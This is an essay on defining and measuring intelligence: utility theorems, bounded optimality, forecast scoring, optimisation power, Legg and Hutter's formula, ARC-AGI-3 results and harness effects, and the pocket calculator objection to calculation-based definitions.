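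Suppose a traveller prefers the morning flight to the evening flight, and either one to not flying. Let the morning flight have a utility of 1 and not flying a utility of 0. She is indifferent between a certain seat on the evening flight and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the morning flight and a 0.4 chance of not flying, so the evening flight has a utility of 0.6. An airline offers her two standby tickets. The red one gives her equal chances of the morning and the evening flight. The blue one gives her a 0.75 chance of the morning flight and a 0.25 chance of not flying. The red ticket has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the blue one has 0.75, so she should take the red.

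By independence, she can replace the evening flight on the red ticket with the gamble she likes equally well. The red ticket then gives her a 0.8 chance of the morning flight and a 0.2 chance of not flying, which is plainly better than the blue ticket.

Breaking the conditions can cost money. If she preferred the morning flight to the evening flight, the evening flight to a night coach, and the night coach to the morning flight, she would pay a little for each exchange until she had her original ticket back and less money. Yudkowsky and Soares call this inefficiency. As they state it, the theorem is roughly that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function.

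This goes further than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given and so can't show that the agent has probabilistic beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences in 1954, but he needed additional assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares mention other results of the same kind, so the fault is more in their explanation than in their argument.

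Whether a sensible person must meet the conditions is also debatable. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known problem for the independence condition. Many people would rather have a million for certain than an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also rather have a 10 per cent chance of five million than an 11 per cent chance of one million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × *u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no utility function for money fits both. Some theorists regard this pair of choices as a mistake, and others think it is reasonable to value certainty itself.

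Meeting all the theorem's conditions makes someone's choices consistent, but not necessarily successful. Carl can meet every condition and still catch the wrong bus. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes can meet them too, since a function that gives every outcome the same number describes her perfectly. The theorem also doesn't show how people make their choices. A person whose choices fit a utility function may have made them by habit, without ever comparing two numbers.

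Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. They conclude only that a mind that does a difficult task very well must in some sense, perhaps unconsciously, be doing belief-like and preference-like work. That interpretation is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem is a good reason to describe an effective agent in terms of beliefs and goals, and it leaves open how far a real brain separates them.

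### Minds with limited time

Nobody can maximise expected utility in the real world. Russell points out that we can't do it even on a chessboard, which is small and fully visible and has known rules. Russell and Subramanian (1995) argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that AI had relied on an ideal of perfect rationality that no system could meet. The economist Herbert Simon had made a similar complaint about his own field forty years earlier. He wanted economists to study the rational behaviour possible with the information and computing capacity that organisms really have (*Bounded Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

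Russell's alternative is bounded optimality. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs. Engineers should aim for the one that does best on average in the environments where the machine has to work, or for any of a few that tie for best. They can then ask which way of making decisions works best for that machine, instead of which action is perfectly rational, a question the machine may be unable to answer in time.

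Suppose Asha didn't know the figures and needed 15 minutes to compare the routes. By then the train's chance would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.65, and the other two routes would be worse. However well she compared them, she couldn't do better than 0.65. If she had a habit of going straight to the station when time is short, she would get 0.9 with hardly any thought.

An agent also has to decide what to think about. Russell proposes that it do whichever computation it expects will improve its decision most quickly. Human chess players seem to do something like this. They look ahead along a few dozen lines at most, and don't spend time working out how they would win if their opponent made a bad reply.

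Defining intelligence as predicting and steering outcomes explains when calculation is intelligent and when it isn't, which defining it as calculation can't easily do. On Russell's account, a calculation is worth making if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time it takes. Someone who calculates less may therefore be acting more intelligently, as Asha does when she runs for the train.

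However, bounded optimality is more useful as a target for engineers than as a scale of intelligence. A very small machine that runs the best program it can hold is boundedly optimal, but it may be far less capable than a much larger machine whose program falls well short of the best it could run. Judging which machine is more intelligent still requires comparing how well they perform.

### Where minds converge

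A coin that may be biased illustrates the claim that good predictors converge when they have the same information. Before anyone tosses it, a woman expects heads with probability 0.8, as if she had already seen eight heads in ten tosses. A man expects heads with probability 0.2, as if he had seen two in ten. They then watch ten tosses, of which five are heads. Her estimate becomes 13/20, or 0.65, and his becomes 7/20, or 0.35. If they instead watch a thousand tosses and see 500 heads, they almost agree: her estimate is 508/1,010, or about 0.503, and his is 502/1,010, or about 0.497.

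Predictors converge on the truth only if they have enough evidence and are open to it. Someone who is certain that every coin is fair will go on expecting heads half the time, however many heads she sees in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that she isn't getting better at predicting. They say that better predictors concentrate their expectations on the truth "almost by definition", which makes the claim hard to refute but less informative than it first appears. Two minds will also converge only on questions they both try to answer. A wine merchant and a sailor may both be excellent forecasters and have few forecasts in common, because what people bother to predict depends on what they want.

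Evidence doesn't make goals converge the way it does predictions. Two friends can agree on every fact about a pizza, including how much each of them will enjoy it, and still want different toppings.

People sometimes change their goals when they learn something. A man who wants to fly to Lisbon to see a friend will no longer want to go when he hears that she has moved to Oslo. But going to Lisbon was only a means to seeing her, which he still wants to do. Whether reasoning can change someone's ultimate goals is an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume thought that reason alone could never supply them, while Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself places requirements on everyone's will. If Kant was right, sufficiently good reasoners might agree about some ultimate goals as well as about facts. Defining intelligence as prediction and steering doesn't refute Kant, but it means that someone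 can be highly intelligent without sharing those goals.

Skill at steering converges to some extent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that one can teach people to drive wherever they hope to go. But the driving instructor can't supply the destination.

### Intelligence as a kind of work

Yudkowsky and Soares also use their comparison with engines to argue that intelligence should be defined by its results. Engines differ so much inside that a physicist has to define them by the work they do.

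Yudkowsky and Soares give equally varied examples of intelligent work. The stock market predicts its own prices, in that today's price for Microsoft shares is a decent guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who knows better can make money by trading until the price changes. The chess program Stockfish steers games toward checkmate, finding moves that lead there whatever a human opponent tries. A market consists of thousands of people buying and selling, Stockfish is software, and neither is built much like a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't require an intelligent thing to contain a learning module or a "spark of desire". Both examples are narrow, and each mainly illustrates half of the definition, but they show that very different mechanisms can do the same kind of work.

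The philosopher Ned Block raised a difficulty for definitions of this sort in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table that people had prepared in advance. A similar table for steering could list the right action for every situation. A machine that followed it would steer outcomes as well as an intelligent agent, yet many people would say that the intelligence belonged to whoever compiled the table.

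A steering theorist can reply that no such table could exist. If a situation depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, the table needs about a million rows, and if it depends on 100, it needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. Any real machine that handles a wide range of situations must have a more compact way of working out what to do. This is a good practical reply, but a theorist who gives it concedes that we care how a thing produces its results, at least in imaginary cases.

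Yudkowsky and Soares write that "words are just words" and that they have no problem with people who define intelligence differently in other contexts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they use "intelligence" to refer to capabilities because their argument is about what very capable machines would do. They allow that a machine could do world-class research thousands of times faster than any person and still not be "truly intelligent" on some definitions, but its effect on the world would be the same.

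Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "linguistic sleight of hand" that puts their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The definition alone can't establish that anyone will build superintelligent machines, or that the machines would want anything harmful, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue for those claims separately. The accusation is stronger against the word "steering", which may lead readers to assume that anything intelligent has purposes of its own. Stockfish steers towards checkmate because programmers gave it that goal, and Albus holds that a system's ultimate goal always comes from outside it.

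## How prediction and steering can be measured

Anyone who defines intelligence by its results needs a way to measure them. Forecasts are fairly easy to score. Steering is harder, because one needs to know what the agent wanted, what else could have happened, and what the agent had to work with. Each of the best-known measures relies on a choice about at least one of these that someone else could reasonably make differently.

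### Scoring a forecast

Rewarding a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happens encourages her to exaggerate, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose she knows that there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. If she truthfully says 80 per cent for rain and 20 per cent for dry weather, she earns 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it doesn't, an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64 because they leave out the second term.) If she claims to be certain of rain, she earns 1 when it rains and nothing when it doesn't, an average of 0.8.

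The remedy is to score the forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. She gets 0 if she was certain and right, −1 if she gave the actual outcome a probability of a half, and −2 if she gave it a quarter. The table shows her expected score for different stated probabilities when the real chance of rain is 80 per cent.

| Claimed chance of rain | Average reward in proportion to the claim | Average logarithmic score, in bits |
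|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.72 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −1.34 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

If she claims 99 per cent instead of 80, she gains about 0.3 bits on each wet day but loses more than 4 bits on each dry one, so she now does best by stating the probability she believes.

Statisticians call a score "proper" if a forecaster can expect to do best by stating her real probabilities. The logarithmic score is proper, and so are others, such as the Brier score, which uses the squared error. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it alone gives the same total however one divides up the questions. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and, if it rains, gives wind a probability of 0.5. If the day is wet and windy, she scores −0.32 for the rain and −1 for the wind. If someone had asked her a single question about both, she would have given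 "wet and windy" a probability of 0.4, which scores −1.32, the same total.

They conclude that there is, roughly speaking, only one really good way to evaluate predictions. That is a little too strong, because two proper scores can disagree about which of two people is the better forecaster. Suppose a bold forecaster gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.001 once, while a cautious one gives it 0.6 all ten times. The bold forecaster wins on total squared error, with about 1.1 to the cautious one's 1.6, but loses on the logarithmic score (base 2), with −11.3 to −7.4. Choosing between the scores requires deciding how bad it is to be almost certain of something false, and the outcomes alone don't determine that.

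A score also doesn't account for how hard the questions were. Someone who forecasts sunshine in the Sahara will score better than most people who forecast rain in Scotland. The evidence is also incomplete, because an agent can usually check only her prediction about the action she takes, not her predictions about the alternatives. Someone who drives to the station by the back road may never find out whether there was a jam on the ring road.

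### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a measure of steering in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, counts those at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved, and divides that count by the total number of possible outcomes. A smaller share means greater optimisation power, which is log<sub>2</sub>(1 ÷ share) in bits.

A panel of ten switches has 1,024 possible settings. If only one setting starts a generator, an engineer who finds it has hit one outcome in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If four settings would start it, finding any one of them is 8 bits. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because real targets can be a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

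The measure is useful only with some idea of what the agent wants. If 30 coin tosses produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, the chance of exactly that sequence was about one in a billion. A mind that wanted that sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation power to get it. Yudkowsky proposes crediting something with a goal only if this shortens the whole description of what one sees, including the description of the goal. Describing a wish for those 30 results takes about 30 bits, so supposing that a mind wished for them doesn't shorten the description. This guards against made-up goals better than simply asking for a "simple" utility function, though people can still disagree about how to write the descriptions.

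The number of bits depends heavily on how someone counts the outcomes, even when the person's actions are the same. The woman with 35 minutes to reach the station caught her train. If the only outcomes are catching and missing it, she achieved one of two, which is 1 bit. If the outcomes are the next 280 minutes, in any of which she might have arrived, 35 of them were early enough, which is 3 bits.

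*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing as well if the agent had done nothing or had taken some standard action. Two bits then mean that this chance was one in four. This sensibly gives little weight to outcomes that were never likely, but the score depends on which default someone picks. If the default is picking a road at random, the woman would have had a certain arrival by one road and a three in four chance by the other, or 0.875 on average, so catching the train was worth only 0.19 bits. If the default is staying at home, she would certainly have missed the train, and catching it was worth infinitely many bits. A reader of the review commented that finding the right default is basically the entire problem, since one has to know already which tasks are hard, for example that getting a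 taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley.

Yudkowsky's measure also uses only the order of the outcomes. An agent that achieves the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities but ends without a satisfactory measure. The zero point and unit of utilities are arbitrary. Measuring from the worst outcome avoids this problem but makes the score depend on which disasters someone lists, including disasters with no chance of happening.

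Yudkowsky had already admitted that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems. He defends it as an ideal to compare practical methods with, like maximising expected utility. That defence is reasonable, but even an ideal measure should have a definite scale, and the scale of this one depends on how one describes the outcomes.

### Deep Blue and ten billion dollars

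A large number of bits doesn't amount to intelligence, even where one can count them. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, a reader imagined a program that must print ten million identical binary digits. Only two of the 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> possible strings meet this goal, so the program scores 9,999,999 bits. A program that fills the same ten million digits with a recording of a nice song scores less, because many more strings would do, even though composing the song is harder.

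Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digit would be harder for someone who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess was right. It seems easy because people immediately see a short program that prints it. He is right, but this means optimisation power measures how rare a result is, not how much thought it takes to find.

He therefore added two requirements, one of which is breadth. Deep Blue steered games of chess well enough to beat Kasparov, but it could do nothing else, and it could not have stopped him from unplugging it. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* makes a similar point about using chess as a test. Taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand is against the rules of chess, but outside games we often call that sort of shortcut clever.

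A measure must also take account of resources. When Yudkowsky published his, the economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished it from wealth and power. In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would make him much better at achieving his goals, but probably no more intelligent. He therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, and Yudkowsky calls the result efficient cross-domain optimisation. Dividing by resources also lowers the score of natural selection, which needed billions of years of trial and error to produce its designs.

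Hanson thought that simply dividing bits by operations made little sense. Yudkowsky considers a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same for both. But 40 bits is a target of about one in a trillion, which a blind guesser could expect to hit in about a trillion guesses. With two trillion guesses, he could expect only 41 bits. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind has done no better than guessing, and the second has done far better. The ratio doesn't show this difference because bits go up with the logarithm of the difficulty and operations don't.

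Money, time, memory and computing also have no common unit. Economists would use market prices, but Yudkowsky objects that this relies on the judgment of whoever sets the prices, and one might want to know how intelligent *they* are. He concedes that his division is "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Such an ordering may not rank two agents when the one with more resources does better.

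I would not call this fatal to the definition.

Muehlhauser gives essentially this answer in *What is Intelligence?*, written for MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. He points out that engineers made great progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on exactly what counts as one. In a footnote, he suggests making the definition more precise by fixing a standard range of goals and environments, with more weight on those people care about, such as doing science.

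### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter had already proposed a standard range of environments, and they tried to choose the weights without asking what people care about. Their formula turns their definition of intelligence into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence.
- π is the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action for every possible history of what it has done and perceived.
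- μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, and Σ<sub>μ</sub> means adding up the results for all such environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with each extra bit of complexity K(μ), so simple environments count most. Each environment supplies its own rewards, so the measure doesn't require knowing what the agent wants. Doing well in a wider range of environments also raises an agent's score, without a separate rule for breadth.

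Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. If the specialist instead earned its full reward only in the environment with the smallest weight, it would score 0.125.

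A very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, because an agent has to know where the rewards are to avoid them all. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a natural way to set the middle of the scale by choosing weights so symmetrical that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. An agent that scores well below one half is then avoiding reward with some skill.

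### Which machine sets the weights?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A universal machine with a built-in command for chess needs only a short program to simulate chess, while another machine may need a long one. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so the two lengths never differ by more than the length of the translator. For pure prediction, switching machines therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes. But a translator can be any length, and in the toy case a difference of two bits cut the specialist's score from 0.5 to 0.125.

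Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of universal machine can almost entirely determine an agent's score. Suppose an agent's first action brings either full reward forever or none, depending on which of two actions it picks. A computer can easily simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and some universal machine gives it a weight of 0.999. On that machine, every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001. The agent has to act before it has seen anything, so its score hardly reflects its intelligence.

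They also examined AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward over all these environments, using the same weights. If AIXI and the test use the same machine, AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction. But AIXI's own machine could have a very short program for an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to some habit and withholds all reward once the agent breaks it. AIXI would then start out assigning a probability near 1 to losing all reward if it broke the habit. It would keep to the habit as long as this brought even a modest reward, and so would never collect the evidence that would correct this estimate.

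In a task that rewards each correctly predicted binary digit, such an AIXI may get only a third of the digits right if it takes into account more than the next reward. Tossing a coin would get half right. The AIXI still learns to predict what follows from the actions it takes, but not what would follow from the actions it doesn't take. Ordinary forecasts of one's own options are hard to check for the same reason. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score as close to the minimum as one likes. They also show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

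Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural. Their proof doesn't show that a sensible machine would rank agents absurdly, only that the formula can't exclude absurd rankings until somebody specifies which machines are sensible. Nobody has managed this yet. In one attempt that Leike and Hutter describe, Markus Müller looked for the machines that other machines can simulate most easily on average, but found that no stable average exists. One could instead require a machine with a short translator to a reference machine, but then people would have to agree on the reference machine.

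*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well, and notes that adding exploration can ease the problem. This helps people who design agents, but an examiner still has to decide how much weight to give each environment.

Even if researchers agreed on a machine, they couldn't calculate the score, because K is uncomputable. To confirm that a program is the shortest, they would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those may run for a very long time, and Turing's proof means that no general method can tell which will eventually stop. Researchers can use the shortest program found so far as an upper limit on K. They can also test agents on a sample of short programs, but then they must again decide which environments to include.

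### Games without instructions

People who build practical tests choose the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games contain no words or numbers, and nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to achieve it. Harder levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

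The foundation wants the test to cover exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, setting goals, and planning. This is very close to the prediction-and-steering definition, except that the player must also discover the goal. But the score depends only on steering. For each level, the examiners divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI system needed, and square the result. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and the examiners limit the credit for using fewer actions than the person.

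This is one way of dividing by resources, but it counts only actions, not the time or money spent on thinking. Trying everything takes many actions. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts. If random play is the default, solving such a level takes at least 13 bits of optimisation power.

The foundation says that humans can solve all the games. More exactly, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Choosing games that people can solve gives the test a definite scale based on human ability. Yudkowsky objected on similar grounds to using IQ tests as a general measure, comparing them to a test of flying ability standardised on the average pigeon.

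When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with one set-up and 99.9 per cent with another, and that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100 per cent with the more favourable set-up.

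Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", about 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

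Other models show the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness researchers built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0.0 on another.

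Software that contains a strategy for particular games adds its designers' intelligence to the model's, but software that only lets a model remember what it was thinking seems more like part of the agent, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, draws a similar line, accepting general-purpose settings open to every customer and rejecting anything made for the test. This is a sensible rule for a competition, but it doesn't solve the older puzzle about a memory and a notebook, because a steering score always measures some combination of agent and equipment.

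There is also some doubt about how broad Opus 5's ability is. Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder describes a separate private test, Guanghan Ning's Witness, on which the model improved much less than on the games. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the model it replaced. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what training data Anthropic used.

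According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand. What a model writes down may not fully explain how it chooses its moves. Still, Astra was one of the most successful players on a test that measures only steering, and it seems to have relied on something Hobbes and Leibniz would have recognised as calculation.

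## The pocket calculator objection

When Hobbes and Leibniz compared reasoning to calculation, people did nearly all the world's calculating. A pocket calculator that costs a few pounds can now multiply two long numbers faster than anyone can read them aloud, which gives critics a short argument against defining intelligence as calculation.

1. If the calculation definition is right, anything with a capacity for calculation is intelligent.
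2. A pocket calculator has a capacity for calculation.
3. A pocket calculator is not intelligent.
4. So the calculation definition is wrong, because it counts too many things as intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep the definition has to reject a premise or amend the definition.

### How much the argument refutes

Someone who equates intelligence with skill at arithmetic has no good answer to this objection. She can't even put the calculator at the bottom of a scale of intelligence, because it multiplies long numbers better than Newton did. But Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions suggests that hardly anyone defends this view.

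If a defender counts any computation that follows rules as calculation, she must admit that a pocket calculator does some. She can add, much as Newell and Simon did, that only a large and suitably organised system is intelligent. This excludes the calculator, but it changes her definition, and she still has to say what kind of organisation she means.

If intelligence is mental ability in general, the defender can say that a calculator has no mental abilities. This reply depends on what "mental" means. A girl who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head is using a mental ability, and the calculator gets the same answer, 408. To count only the girl's multiplication as intelligence, the defender has to explain why hers is mental and the calculator's isn't. Saying that hers happens in a mind doesn't help much, because we would then need to know which things have minds.

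She could instead use the word "general" to exclude the calculator, since it is narrow. But if someone built a machine that passed every test of *g*, she would have to call it intelligent or go back to explaining what "mental" means.

### Does a calculator think?

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) argued that his pocket calculator thinks, because calculating is thinking and his calculator calculates. Most people accept both premises but reject the conclusion. Hauser accepted it, and thought that a calculator's sums are as mental as a person's.

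He then examined four features that philosophers have used to tell minds from everything else: consciousness, autonomy, unity and intentionality (being about something). He held each to the same standard. A test for thinking is no good if, applied to people as strictly as to machines, it implies that people don't think or that we can't tell whether they do.

He rejects consciousness as a test for thinking because nobody can observe anyone else's. If we relied on it, he argues, we should seriously doubt that our neighbours think, and we don't. But we need only good evidence that other people are conscious, not proof, and other people have brains like ours, grew up in much the same way and wince at the same things. A calculator shares none of these traits. Someone could therefore apply the test evenly and still have good reason to conclude that people think and calculators don't.

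The complaint about autonomy is that computers do only what we tell them. Hauser replied that if we know by introspection that we are free, we can't know that anyone else is, and that without introspection we can't be sure even of our own freedom. His argument is stronger here, since it is hard to say what freedom people have that machines must lack.

A more promising requirement is unity, the view that a thing thinks only if it has enough mental abilities that work together. A device that only does sums doesn't qualify. Hauser allowed that such a rule would exclude his calculator without excluding him. But if he programmed his laptop to add by exactly the same procedure as the calculator, it would be odd to say that only the laptop adds, merely because it can also do other things. He also complained that nobody had explained how many other abilities a thing needs, which ones, or why.

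He concluded only that something thinks if it does at least one kind of thinking, such as doubting, judging, expecting or calculating. He did not claim that his calculator is conscious or autonomous, or that it has a unified self. If his opponents meant something stricter by "thinking", he left it to them to define it.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, tried to do so in the same issue of the journal, in *Because mere calculating isn't thinking* (1993). He and Hauser had first debated the question at a conference in Chicago in 1991. Their joint report, also called *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005), combines Hauser's essay, Rapaport's comments and Hauser's reply.

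Rapaport distinguished thinking in a minimal sense, which means having at least one mental ability, from thinking in a maximal sense, which means having all or most of them. Roughly, something that thinks in the maximal sense could pass the Turing Test, in which a machine converses by text and a judge tries to tell it from a person. He agreed that a calculator thinks in the minimal sense, but found this unexciting. A calculator doesn't think in the maximal sense, because it lacks a full theory of arithmetic and can't set its own problems or interpret its answers.

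Hauser answered that this is a difference of amount, not of meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. He added that his cat would also fail the Turing Test, even though she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out.

He is right about "water", but English also has the word "lake", and nobody calls a glass of water a very small lake. The word "intelligent" may work like "lake" and apply only to things with a good deal of mental ability, even though a calculator's small amount of it is real.

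Even if Hauser is right that his calculator thinks, critics could still say that it isn't intelligent, because a person who reasons badly is still thinking. Ned Block made a related distinction in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He pointed out that people debating the Turing Test use "intelligent" to mean something closer to being able to think at all, rather than in the sense in which we call one person more intelligent than another.

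Hauser gives people who deny that calculators think a reason to be less sure. He suspects that they deny it because they fear what they would have to say about bigger computers if they accepted that calculators think. Descartes reasoned similarly about animals. He denied that any animal has a mind, partly because he saw no reason to credit some animals and not all, and he found it incredible that oysters and sponges should have minds.

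### Does a calculator even calculate?

The philosopher Fred Dretske rejected the second premise, that a calculator calculates, although it looks like the safest of the three. He did so first in *Machines and the mental* (1985), then argued in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) that computers don't perform arithmetic but manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. In his view, we do the adding, using the calculator as an instrument, and the symbols carry no information for the machine because they have no relevance to it.

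*On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla that supports part of this. Two machines go through the same steps with the numerals 115 and 20, and each displays 5. The first machine uses decimal notation, so it has found the greatest common divisor. The second uses base thirteen, in which the same numerals stand for 187 and 26. The greatest common divisor of those numbers is 1, so the second machine's answer is wrong. What a machine has worked out therefore seems to depend on what its numerals stand for, which the steps alone don't determine.

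It is less clear that the machine has to know what they stand for. Rapaport recalls following an assistant's instructions for a spreadsheet, typing two numbers and clicking on some cells, with no idea that he was adding. He leaves open whether he was. If he was, we can't conclude that a calculator doesn't add just because it doesn't know what it is doing.

Robert Cummins, another philosopher, set a much weaker standard in *Interpretational Semantics*, where adding just means being described by the plus function. A calculator easily meets this standard. A bucket into which someone pours two litres of water and then three might also meet it, unless we limit which descriptions count.

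Dretske's account of what gives a symbol its meaning, as Hauser explains it, is that the word "dog" means dogs to a person because the sight or sound of a dog can bring it to mind, whereas a computer that stores the sentence "dogs are animals" has never had any contact with dogs. Hauser objected that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she had never seen or heard, and those words were not meaningless to her. He added that nobody can see or hear a number. At most, he argued, someone who means two by "2" must be able to count something, and a person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths. Hauser thought that a calculator could count key presses. Rapaport denied that a pocket calculator can do even this, but he thought it enough that the keys and the display connect with internal states that stand for numbers.

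Dretske was arguing against thinking machines, but someone who defines intelligence as calculation could use his argument to say that a pocket calculator doesn't calculate and so isn't a counterexample. They could then no longer define calculation simply as following fixed rules. They would have to add that the symbols matter to whatever is using them, and it is hard to see how numbers could matter to something with no needs or aims. A shopkeeper cares whether a bill comes to £56 or £65 because she wants to be paid. This defence therefore relies on goals, which are already part of the definition of intelligence as predicting and steering outcomes.

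### Amending the definition

Another possible reply is that a calculator is intelligent, but only to a very small degree. It is then hard to say where intelligence stops. Rapaport imagines a calculator that can only add, and then one that can only add 2 and 3. He next imagines a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and then a sheet of paper with the whole sum written on it. He suspects that the boundary lies between devices that carry out a procedure and things that only record its result. That seems sensible, and it would count the calculator as intelligent. But the reply works only if the calculator ranks near the bottom of the scale, and it would rank near the top if the scale measured only calculating skill.

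So the defender needs to measure something more, and the obvious candidate is breadth. An ordinary laptop has far more of it than a pocket calculator, since it can run almost any program, but Rapaport denied that this makes it think. He argued that word processing isn't a mental ability and that a laptop's programs have nothing to do with one another. He was more willing to attribute thinking to an imaginary package in which a calculator, a spreadsheet, a database and endless other programs worked as a single unit and shared all their data.

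A calculation theory of intelligence can require breadth without becoming a theory of steering. Legg and Hutter require an agent to achieve goals in many environments, while a calculation theorist can require it to solve many kinds of problem, such as sums, syllogisms and analogies, without mentioning its goals. Someone has to decide which problems to include, but steering theorists have to make the same choice about environments.

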